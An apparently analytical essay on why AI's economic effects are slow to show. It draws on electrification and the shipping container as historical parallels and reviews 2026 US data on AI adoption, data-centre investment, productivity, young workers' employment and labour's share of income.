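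Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the method to American data. After they adjusted for the unrecorded assets that go with computer hardware and software, the level of TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. They inferred the value of these assets from the stock market, where investors often value a company at more than its recorded assets are worth. This approach is reasonable, but share prices also reflect monopoly power and optimism. Even if the estimate is right, 15.9% over several decades adds well under one percentage point a year to growth, while growth in output per hour had slowed by more than two percentage points. The J-curve can therefore explain some of the Solow paradox but probably not most of it.

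Electrification doesn't show a clear J either. The factory data fit a delayed rise in productivity better than a dip followed by a rise. In the index that Devine reprints, output per hour never falls from one decade to the next. Output per unit of capital does fall, by about half between 1879 and 1919, and then recovers by about 50% in the 1920s. Factories that paid for both motors and shafts would have contributed to the fall, but the fall began before factories had many motors.

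### Were factories waiting for cheap power?

If reorganisation takes decades, even factories with cheap electricity should have had to wait for productivity gains. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) tested this with census data on industries in large American urban counties from 1890 to 1940. Early utilities could not send power far at a reasonable cost, so a factory's access to cheap electricity depended heavily on how near it was to a hydroelectric plant. Some industries also needed much more power than others, even before electricity arrived.

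Fiszbein and colleagues measured the productivity gap between power-intensive industries and others in counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant, then compared it with the gap in counties farther away. This removes any advantage that all industries in a county shared or that one industry had in every county. Near the plants, power-intensive industries had gained an extra 4% in output per worker by 1900 and about 11% by 1920. When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries across the whole sample, ignoring location, they found no clear gain until 1930. The national delay was long because the average combined a few places that benefited quickly with many that had no cheap power.

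They conclude that the main barrier was the price of electricity, or the lack of any supply, rather than the need to reorganise. Factories near the power plants reorganised within ten years of electricity's arrival, using more capital per worker and employing people in a wider variety of occupations.

This is the most serious challenge to David's account, though it leaves the 1920s largely unexplained. The advantage of being near a hydroelectric plant stopped growing in 1920, just as productivity began to rise quickly across the country. Comparing places cannot detect a gain that they all share. Fiszbein and colleagues had figures on electricity use by county and industry only for 1920, so for most years they infer its effect from location and the need for power. They show that some factories gained early, but the much larger rise after 1919 may still have required the redesigned factory.

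Evidence from individual factories supports a mixture of causes. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) tracks 714 cotton mills in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, as the share using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. Mills that electrified raised their output per worker by about 10% and their TFP by about 9% compared with mills that did not. Because the two figures are so close, extra machinery and power cannot account for much of the gain, which Damron attributes to rearranging the factory. Mills that ran entirely on electricity also did much better than those that combined it with steam or water, although the fully electric mills may have been better managed to begin with.

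Damron then examines why some factories held back from electrifying. In other industries, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify than those farther away, which supports the argument about supply. Corporations electrified more often than partnerships or individual owners, mainly because they had more capital. Among the cotton mills, those with steam engines were more likely to switch than those with water wheels, which Damron attributes to the money owners had already invested in water power.

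The two explanations are hard to separate. A mill owner with a good water wheel may reject electricity as too expensive, but the comparison is with a wheel that is already there and a building designed around it. A lower price for power would lead the owner to switch sooner, and so would the need for a new building. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, use both explanations. They say that electrification gained momentum only after 1914 to 1917, when the utilities' rates fell substantially, but they attribute the slow pace before the 1920s largely to old factories that were too useful to replace.

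The disagreement is therefore about how much each cause mattered. A lack of cheap power was probably the main thing delaying the first, modest gains, which came quickly wherever cheap power was available. The larger gains required both cheap power and a new factory layout, and owners often put off changing the layout until they were building anyway.

### Immigration, wages and latecomers

David and Wright also call the purely technological explanation inadequate. Manufacturing TFP grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s, and 13 of 14 major industry groups sped up. Such a broad change suggests a common cause. Electricity is an obvious candidate, but the labour market had also changed for all these industries. Before 1914 more than a million European immigrants had arrived each year. The war stopped them, and then Congress restricted immigration. After 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers,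 relative to prices, was 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier.

High wages gave employers a reason to redesign their factories and keep workers who knew the machines, and the investment boom of the 1920s provided the money for new buildings. Damron cites estimates that electrification produced between a quarter and a half of the growth in manufacturing total factor productivity from 1919 to 1929.

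Britain electrified under different labour market conditions from the United States and had a smaller productivity surge. Its manufacturing TFP grew by 0.6% a year before 1914 and 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937. It started late and built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, but by the end of the 1930s its factories had caught up with American ones in using electric power. Japan had switched to electric power more completely than the United States by 1930. Many small Japanese workshops had never had a steam engine, so they went straight from hand work to small electric motors. Both countries could copy methods that Americans had spent decades working out, and Japan had less old equipment to write off.

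### How long countries take to adopt a technology

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured such differences in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), using data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The technologies included railways, telephones, electricity and the internet. For each technology in each country, they estimated the adoption lag, the time between the technology's invention and its adoption there.

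Historical records seldom show when a country adopted a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the shape of the growth in its use. In their model, use grows very fast at first, as the country gains access to successive versions of the technology, and then more slowly. The bend in the curve indicates how long ago adoption began. A poor country may have few telephones because it adopted them late or because few people can afford them, and the shape of the curve helps distinguish the two. The method depends on the model being roughly right about that shape.

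On average, countries adopted technologies 45 years after their invention. The lag varied widely across countries and technologies, and countries adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. Part of that trend could be an artefact, because the average for a recent invention excludes countries that have not yet adopted it. But the trend spans two centuries and is a good reason to doubt that AI must take as long as electricity did.

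Comin and Hobijn's 45 years measure how long a country takes to start using a technology, not how long the technology takes to raise productivity. The United States started to use electricity almost at once, and its factories had motors by the mid-1880s, but productivity did not surge until more than 30 years later. People who study this delay are also studying technologies that eventually paid off, so they may overestimate how often waiting is worthwhile. Comin and Hobijn's evidence that countries now adopt technologies sooner doesn't show whether companies have become any quicker at reorganizing their work around them.

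## Why do people stop noticing technologies that succeed?

The electric motor took about 40 years to transform American factories, and today hardly anyone thinks about it. In *The Computer for the 21st Century*, Weiser (1991) counted 22 motors and 25 solenoids, which are electromagnets that push or pull a part, in the workshop manual of a typical car. They start the engine, clean the windscreen and lock the doors. A very attentive driver might be able to tell when each one was running, but would have no reason to.

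If people stop noticing a technology once it works, their boredom with it is a poor guide to how much it has changed, and this may also be true of AI.

### Skill and concealment

Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at the research centre PARC in California, opened an article with the claim that "the most profound technologies are those that disappear". He attributed this to human psychology rather than to the technology. When people learn something well enough, they stop being aware of it. For example, they take in the words on a street sign without deciding to read them.

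People read street signs without thinking about it because they have practised reading for years. Drivers have learned nothing about the motors in their cars, but don't notice them because engineers put them out of sight. AI could go unnoticed for either reason. If a supplier adds a model to a company's payroll software, the clerks may never know it is there. People stop noticing a chatbot only if they use it often enough to stop thinking about how to use it.

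Weiser wanted computers to vanish too, and imagined hundreds of them in each room, some as small as a sticky note. Ovens and thermostats now contain computers that people rarely think about. But the computer that spread furthest, the smartphone, did not vanish. It has the kind of attention-grabbing screen that Weiser hoped to leave behind, and many of the companies that write software for it earn more when people look at it for longer.

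### Infrastructure for whom?

In *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (1996), Susan Leigh Star and Karen Ruhleder studied software that never became an unnoticed part of biologists' work. It was a shared electronic library of genetic maps, research notes and a newsletter for about 1,400 biologists who studied a tiny worm. Star and Ruhleder visited laboratories to see how people used it. Most of the biologists they interviewed praised the system, but most had not signed on. Some turned to the early World Wide Web instead.

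Star and Ruhleder concluded that infrastructure is a relationship between a system and the people who rely on it. A cook relies on the water supply to make dinner, a plumber works on the same pipes, and a city planner treats them as a variable in a complex calculation. It therefore makes more sense to ask *when* and for whom something is infrastructure than to ask what infrastructure is.

They list eight properties, most of which are easy to see in a wall socket. The socket is part of a larger structure, the building. People can plug in a kettle without arranging a supply each time, and the same supply will be there tomorrow and in the next town. Locals know which plug fits, but foreign visitors have to find out. The plug follows a standard. Electricity prices affect when factories run their night shifts, and the night shifts affect the prices. Engineers extend the network from what is already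 there, as telecoms companies did when they laid optical fibre along old railway lines. People notice the socket when the power fails.

Star and Ruhleder reject the image of infrastructure sinking into the background because it is true only for some people. The internet does not work as a means of communication for a blind person without a Braille terminal. In 1999 Star urged researchers to study boring things, such as plugs, standards and bureaucratic forms. Studying them can be worse than reading a telephone book, but they preserve the results of old arguments about how a system should work.

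### Use and novelty

The historian David Edgerton thinks that scholars make the mistake of paying attention to technologies mainly when they are new. In *From innovation to use* (1999), he argued that most English-language history of technology is about innovation, and that it confuses innovation with technology. In *The hosepipe and other revolutionary icons* (2007), he complains that the standard stories concentrate on big technologies around the time they were invented and leave out corrugated iron, asbestos cement and the hosepipe. These stories also give a misleading picture of the Second World War. German military power owed more to the horse than to the V-2 rocket, and the German army used horses more intensively than Napoleon's armies had.

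In *How uses, not innovations, drive human technology*, a review of Edgerton's book *The Shock of the Old*, Shapin draws the lesson that the more a technology matters in people's lives, the less they often notice it. That is too strong if it is meant as a general rule. Edgerton's examples are memorable because they are surprising, and nobody has drawn a random sample of technologies to see whether the dull ones matter more. Cars and smartphones are both conspicuous and important. The examples do show that the attention a technology gets can differ from its importance, so a historian has to measure use separately.

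### The moving meaning of "AI"

Stanford's *Defining AI*, part of a 2016 report on the field, describes an "AI effect" in which a new technique comes into common use, people get used to it, and they stop considering it AI. They then apply the term to something newer. As a result, people who ask what AI has achieved tend to leave out its older successes.

*Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* (Maese) reports a Gallup survey from late 2024 in which 36% of American adults said they had used a product with AI features in the past week. When Gallup asked about six kinds of product, including weather forecasts, navigation apps and online shopping, 99% had used at least one and 83% had used four or more. The gap is partly a result of Gallup's definition, since someone who checks the weather and doesn't call it "using AI" has not obviously made a mistake. But it also fits the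 AI effect, in which people stop thinking of a technology as AI once it becomes familiar.

Chatbots have not yet faded from notice. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). About three in ten named chatbots. Only 3 to 4% named search engines, although 60% said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. About half of adults did not use chatbots. In Star and Ruhleder's sense, chatbots are not yet infrastructure for most Americans, though they may be for many programmers.

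### The box that changed the docks

The shipping container is a good test of whether a dull technology can have large effects, because economists have tried to measure its effects. *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2015) also gives a short history of how the container spread.

Before shipping containers, dockers moved barrels, sacks and crates on and off ships largely by hand, and a ship often spent two-thirds of its productive time in port. In a 1964 estimate of the cost of sending a truckload of medicine from Chicago to Nancy in France, port costs made up about 49% of the total and the ocean crossing about 24%, so a faster ship would have done little to reduce the port costs.

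On 26 April 1956 a converted tanker, the *Ideal-X*, carried 58 containers from Newark to Houston for Malcom McLean, an American trucking entrepreneur. Railway companies had experimented with sealed boxes before the Second World War. McLean understood that the box would be worthwhile only with new cranes, ships, ports, trucks, trains and storage yards. The first crane designed for containers started work in January 1959. It could load a 40,000-pound box every three minutes, or 400 tons an hour, more than 40 times the average for a gang of dockers.

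At first, shipping companies chose container sizes to suit their own cargo and routes. The first ships built to carry only containers used 35-foot boxes, the longest that trucks could carry on American highways, while other companies preferred much smaller ones. In 1961 the US Federal Maritime Board set standard lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet and limited its construction subsidies to ships designed for them. The International Standards Organization adopted those lengths in 1964, along with a few smaller sizes that Europeans wanted, and agreed on rules for strength and lifting in 1965. A railway in one country could then handle a box from a shipping line in another.

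Once container sizes were standard, leasing companies expanded their fleets, and shippers could rent containers instead of buying them. In 1967, eleven European railways set up a joint company to carry containers across the continent. Because the box stayed sealed from the factory to the customer, dockers had fewer chances to steal from it. The cost of insurance on trade between Australia and Europe fell from 24p to 4p a ton.

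International container services began in 1966, ten years after the *Ideal-X* sailed. Of the 157 countries that Bernhofen and colleagues studied, 122 handled their first containers between 1966 and 1983. Change within a country could be much faster. In Britain, the share of seaborne trade suitable for containers that actually travelled in them rose from about 20% in 1967 to about 80% in 1973.

The shipping container drastically changed work on the docks. Between 1965 and 1970–71, the amount of cargo a British or European docker handled rose from 1.7 tons an hour to 30. The journey from Europe to Australia fell from 70 days to 34, and ships that had once loaded at any of 11 European ports now used three. London and Liverpool, which had dominated British trade for centuries, lost business to Tilbury and Felixstowe. But shoppers who lived and worked away from the ports would have seen the same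 goods on the shelf, perhaps a little cheaper, so the container's near-term effects were boring to them.

Few people expected the shipping container to do much for trade. Many transport analysts in the 1950s and 1960s thought it would serve only a niche. Studies in the 1960s generally assumed that existing trade would keep growing as before, with cargo gradually moving into containers.

### How much trade did the container create?

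Bernhofen and colleagues used trade figures for hundreds of products from 1962 to 1990 and looked at how trade changed over periods of about five years. In simplified form, their equation is:

change in log trade = a × (both countries now use containers) + b × (both use containers and the product fits in one) + trade agreements + country, product and time effects

The first coefficient, a, compares pairs of countries that had adopted containers with pairs that had not. Among 22 rich countries it was 0.99 in the first period, and the delayed effects in the next two periods were 0.84 and 0.77. The three add up to about 2.6 on a logarithmic scale, so trade after 15 years was about 13 times what it would otherwise have been, an increase of 1,240%. By the same method, a free-trade agreement raised trade by 68%.

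The 13-fold estimate of the container's effect on trade is an average over many flows of products between countries. Half of the flows were worth less than $78,000, and a flow that small can multiply many times without adding much to total trade. World trade grew only about sevenfold between the early 1960s and 1990, so the container cannot have multiplied the total by 13.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since countries may have built container ports because they expected their trade to grow. Bernhofen and colleagues checked whether trade between future adopters was already growing unusually fast before containers arrived. Among rich countries it was not in the main analysis, but some alternative versions showed a difference. Across all 157 countries, it was already growing faster. They conclude that one can attribute the extra trade to the container "only with caution".

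The second coefficient, b, is more believable but much smaller. In 1968 German engineers classified products by whether they would fit in a container. Bernhofen and colleagues looked at trade between countries that both used containers, and compared the products that fitted with those that did not, such as some steel goods and heavy machinery. For the rich countries, trade in the suitable products grew by an extra 17.4% over five years, with no clear gain after that. There was no sign of a difference between the two groups of products before containers arrived.

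This comparison leaves out anything that helped all products alike, such as less crowded ports and better railways, so 17.4% probably understates the whole effect, though it is unclear by how much. Other economists have found only a modest role for transport costs. Bernhofen and colleagues cite one study in which tariff cuts did more than three times as much as cheaper transport to increase trade among rich countries. David Hummels found that ocean freight rates rose from 1974 to 1984, as higher oil prices cancelled out the savings from containers. But he suspected that the main gains came from better service, which price indices don't measure. A manufacturer benefits when its goods arrive 36 days sooner, even if the freight bill is the same.

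### Where large benefits hide

A benefit can be large in total but too small for any one person to notice. Suppose better shipping saves each of 340 million Americans 30 cents a week. Together they save about $5.3 billion a year, but few will notice the 30 cents. If the same change costs 20,000 dockers $50,000 a year each, the total loss is only $1 billion, but the dockers will strike and the strike will be widely reported.

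Falling prices also make a successful technology look smaller in the economic accounts. Suppose households spend $1,000 a year on a product, its price drops by 90%, and they buy five times as much. They now spend $500. Statisticians who adjust for prices will record the fivefold rise in quantity, but they weight each product's growth by spending on it. Because spending on this product has halved, later improvements add less to measured growth.

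A free service has a weight of zero. A driver who uses a free map on a phone may stop buying a $20 road atlas. Gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces, then loses the sale of the atlas and gains nothing directly from the better map. The map's owner may earn money from advertising, but that income measures what advertisers will pay, which can be much more or much less than the map is worth to drivers. The same applies when someone uses a free chatbot to explain a letter from the tax office.

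None of this is evidence that any particular unnoticed technology has large benefits. Most things that people ignore are minor, and saying that the benefits don't show up in the statistics is a convenient excuse for a product that does very little. The case for the shipping container is strong because people measured tons of cargo handled per hour and days at sea. A claim about AI's hidden benefits needs similar evidence, such as how long a task takes with and without it.

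### Voters and data centres

Infrastructure attracts plenty of attention while companies are building it. On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters went against the data centres on every measure except one in Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

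*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives. They therefore came disproportionately from places where opponents had already organised, which makes the results less representative of the average American town. The measures also varied widely. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists outright bans in several Ohio towns, advisory votes in Illinois, and a Wisconsin rule requiring voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million.

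Still, the opposition extended beyond a few towns. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, had approved a permanent ban with 88% of the vote, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

The voters worried mostly about the data centres' use of water, electricity and land, and about noise and pollution. An organiser in northern Florida told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on a door. Yet, as Mahoney points out, people need data centres for almost everything they do online, including watching television and scrolling through social media. Someone who votes against a data centre can stream a film from another one the same day without thinking about it.

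People can notice the construction a technology requires without noticing its use, and vice versa. Using AI could become as dull as Evans expects while data centers become an issue that decides elections. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after a campaign that called his opponent "the face of data centers".

People may also keep noticing infrastructure after it is built. A data centre's neighbours, for example, may hear its cooling system for as long as it runs. *On making infrastructure visible* (Pinch, 2010) describes local disputes over things as mundane as traffic-calming measures and invisible dog fences. Infrastructure is in the foreground for the people in such disputes, as it is for Star and Ruhleder's plumber.

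## What has AI changed in the economy by late 2026?

American statistics show the construction of data centres much more clearly than the use of AI. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their Federal Reserve review in June 2026, found that investment, the prices of some components and AI companies' revenue had risen sharply. These rises contrast with the light use of AI and its small effects on jobs and productivity, described earlier. Data from the summer and autumn mostly show the same pattern, although output grew unusually fast in the third quarter.

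### How many firms use AI?

The US Census Bureau regularly asks hundreds of thousands of businesses about AI. The share that had used it in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025 (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. The new wording caused the jump, so the figures before and after the change don't form a single trend.

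On the new question, the share of firms that reported using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It then rose to 24.6% by late September, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied. That is an increase of about 40% in less than a year, though three-quarters of firms still answered no.

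Large firms use AI more than small ones. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) averaged the six most recent surveys as of October and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. The share of workers whose employer uses AI is therefore higher than the share of firms that use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that around the turn of the year 18% of firms used AI and that these firms employed 32% of workers.

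Other sources give much higher figures. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) reports that more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product in September. But that figure appears to describe customers of Ramp, a company that provides business payment cards, and they may not be typical. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives Ramp's rate as 55.9%. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of the firms used AI. Workers may also use chatbots that their employers don't count. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of American workers used generative AI for work in November 2025.

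| What the survey counts | When | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI in any business function | September–October 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied, from Census data |
| The same, firms with 250 or more employees | Average to October 2026 | 40.7% | Willison, from Census data |
| US workers using generative AI for work | November 2025 | about 41% | Allen |
| Ramp's business customers paying for AI | September 2026 | 55.9% | Benaich |
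| Firms using AI, according to executives in four countries | Published early 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |

None of these rates measures how much people use AI. More than two-thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it regularly, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI let an executive do three hours' work in that time, it would save less than 4% of a 40-hour week. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which also surveyed American executives, calls adoption "widespread but shallow".

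Evans's prediction that AI will reach companies as ordinary software spending is hard to check against official data. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, point out that the US national accounts have no line for AI. The accounts therefore can't show what share of company technology budgets goes to AI.

### Data centres, memory chips and revenue

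Companies are spending about $840 billion a year on American data centres and the equipment in them, according to an estimate in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) by Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers. That is about 2.5% of GDP, already more than in the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* projects a total of $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, most of it not yet spent. That would be larger relative to the economy than the railway boom.

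Prices have risen for the things data centres need, especially memory chips. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, suggests watching South Korean export prices, because two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make roughly 70% of the world's DRAM, the standard computer memory. Software prices have also risen, perhaps partly because suppliers have added AI features. Carollo and colleagues think these increases have been large enough to raise overall inflation, so even people who don't use AI may have paid slightly more because of it.

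The companies that make AI models have grown so fast that they now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's sales, according to Carollo and colleagues. This is good evidence that customers want the product, but weaker evidence that they are producing more with it, since a firm pays the same subscription whether its staff use the tool well or badly.

While AI investment has boomed, other investment has shrunk. Furman calculates that private investment apart from computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Spending on factory construction fell by 22% over the past year, adjusted for costs. The AI boom may have contributed by keeping interest rates higher, but factory building can fall for many other reasons.

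### Why has so much spending added so little to GDP?

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, or about 1.1% over the three months, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The agency first estimated the annual rate at 3.4%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to consumer spending and to business investment driven by the AI build-out and software. Quarterly growth is erratic, and the annual rate was only 0.2% at the end of 2025.

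Furman estimates that building data centres has raised GDP by only about 0.3% in total since the boom began in mid-2024, a small part of that 4.3%.

The estimate starts from spending above its earlier trend, which reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Furman assumes that 75% of this went on imports. When an American company buys a $30,000 processor from Taiwan, statisticians add $30,000 to investment and subtract $30,000 for imports, so GDP doesn't change. Removing the imports leaves:

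1.3% × (1 − 0.75) ≈ 0.3% of GDP

To account for indirect effects, Furman used FRB/US, a model of the American economy that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting. In the model, people who earn money from the boom spend some of it, while higher interest rates discourage other spending, such as house-building. The final effect was still about 0.3%, and the boom lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points.

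The rise in share prices during the boom may have mattered as much, because shareholders who feel richer spend more. Including this spending, Furman estimates the total effect at 0.6% of GDP. Furman warns that this is only one model. Trade data suggest that the true import share could be higher than 75%, which would make the effect of the building even smaller.

A year earlier, Fortune (2025) reported a much larger figure, Furman's calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 92% of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025. That figure counted all the equipment at its full price, including imports. Furman said at the time that without AI, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and growth elsewhere might have made up about half the difference, so the economy would not necessarily have stalled.

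The part of the spending that raises GDP does not in itself raise productivity. Suppose a company hires 1,000 people to build a data centre, and each produces as much per hour as the average American worker. Output and hours rise in proportion, so output per hour stays the same. The building counts towards GDP in the year of construction, even if nobody ever uses the servers. Any productivity gain from AI has to come later, from customers who use the computing power to produce more per hour.

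### Has productivity sped up?

Productivity growth has picked up, but the increase is hard to connect to AI. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, against 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In the third quarter of 2026 it grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, but over the full year it grew by only 2.4%. Carollo and colleagues think the recent improvement mostly reflects things that happened before generative AI spread.

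Total factor productivity shows even less sign of a boom. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a version that removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that this measure grew by just 0.07% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by roughly 2.5%. One year of data is weak evidence, and the productivity J-curve may be temporarily lowering the measure.

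If AI were behind the pickup in productivity growth, the pickup should be strongest in the industries that can use AI most. Soto and colleagues ranked industries by exposure to AI, with information, finance and professional services at the top and construction and hotels near the bottom. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, but it also did so before generative AI, and the pattern hasn't clearly changed.

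One official measure looks more like a boom. Output per hour at nonfinancial corporations, a group that excludes banks and many small businesses, rose by 5.0% over the year. Statisticians calculate this sector's output from the incomes it generates, and its profits per unit of output rose by 18.7%, so part of the productivity increase may reflect unusual profits. The figure is worth considering, but being more exciting is not a reason to prefer it to the broader measure.

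Furman suggested at a seminar in July that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article in the Chinese business press. In this account, most firms have not yet used AI on a large scale, and some have become less productive because they employ people to explore what it can do. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, is more sceptical and told 冯 that total factor productivity growth in 2026 had been negative.

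In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under 0.5% a year. Executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues were more positive about the gains so far, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived.

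### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most worrying evidence about jobs concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms, to follow the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month. The study sorted occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up. Software development and customer service are typical exposed occupations.

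Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. The exposed groups therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others. In July 2025 the gap was 15%.

Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them, and base pay has not changed in the same way. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising in those where people use it mainly to help with their own work.

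Total employment looks much less alarming. Across workers of all ages, it rose by about 6% at the firms overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses from AI, though the national average may reasonably seem irrelevant to a graduate who has applied for many programming jobs without finding one.

They do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already following somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they control for the education each occupation requires, although this may remove part of AI's effect if models are best at knowledge that people learn from books. The gap is also larger in the ADP records, which over-represent large firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys.

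But some rival explanations have weakened. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they account for remote work. It has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so expensive borrowing is unlikely to explain all of it.

In Denmark, however, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that a similar decline among young workers in exposed occupations was not strongly linked to whether a worker's own firm had adopted generative AI, according to the summary in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). If firms were replacing juniors with chatbots, we would expect those with chatbots to cut junior jobs the most. This suggests that something else, such as weaker demand for what these occupations produce, may be affecting adopters and non-adopters alike.

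Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can miss job losses, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out. Adopters may be growing faster anyway, which would hide a loss of junior jobs. A firm may also stop hiring because it expects to use AI next year, and researchers would then count it as a non-adopter. These objections make the Danish study less decisive, but they don't show a link between adoption and job losses. AI is a plausible cause of part of the 19% gap, but nobody has shown how much.

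More recent evidence is also mixed. In the winter of 2025–26 the Census Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. According to Tabarrok, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease, almost the same as two years earlier. But graduates whom a firm would have hired without AI are harder for a manager to count than staff who left. In their main model, Highfill and Samuels even associate AI with a shift *towards* younger workers, although their results depend on the model.

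### Labour's smaller share

Wages and benefits made up 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Gross domestic income is everything people and companies earn from production, including profits. If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 that workers received less than half of it.

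The Bureau of Labor Statistics has a different measure of labour's share, which covers businesses outside farming and includes an allowance for the work of the self-employed. On this measure, labour's share was 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*), so the long decline began more than two decades before ChatGPT.

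Workers' share can shrink while their pay rises. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices, rose by 0.7% over the year to the third quarter, while output per hour rose by 2.4%. AI replacing workers could produce this gap, but so could companies raising their prices faster than their wages.

AI could have lowered labour's share without replacing any workers. If a chip designer's profits double because of demand for AI processors, total profits rise and labour's share falls, even if no employer has automated any jobs. To show that automation was responsible, researchers would need to find that labour's share fell fastest in the firms or industries that use AI most, and the national figure of 49.6% isn't broken down that way.

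### How soon could a larger effect show?

Official statistics would miss some of AI's benefits even if those benefits were large. Statisticians infer the output of many services from revenue, and Soto and colleagues warn that falling prices can distort the result. Suppose a law firm uses AI to draft contracts in half the time and halves its fee. Clients get the same contracts for less money, but unless the price index captures the cut, the firm's output will appear to have halved. AI's benefits can also appear in industries other than the one that sells it, where the statistics don't identify AI as the cause. If a factory uses AI to reduce waste, for example, the gain is counted under manufacturing.

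Small gains are also hard to distinguish from the economy's ordinary ups and downs. The executives' forecast amounts to a little under half a percentage point a year, while revisions alone moved the latest yearly figure for productivity growth from 2.1% to 2.4%. If we assume, for illustration, that growth typically strays one percentage point from its average in any year and that the years are independent, a four-year average would typically be off by half a point (1 ÷ √4), about as much as the forecast gain. Cutting the error to a quarter of a point would take 16 years of data.

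A gain of that size could therefore begin now and still be in dispute in 2031. Comparing industries might reveal it sooner. Soto and colleagues suggest looking for a growing productivity gap between the industries most and least exposed to AI, though the two groups may differ for other reasons. They also suggest watching whether heavy investment starts to coincide with higher productivity, and whether the trouble in exposed jobs spreads.

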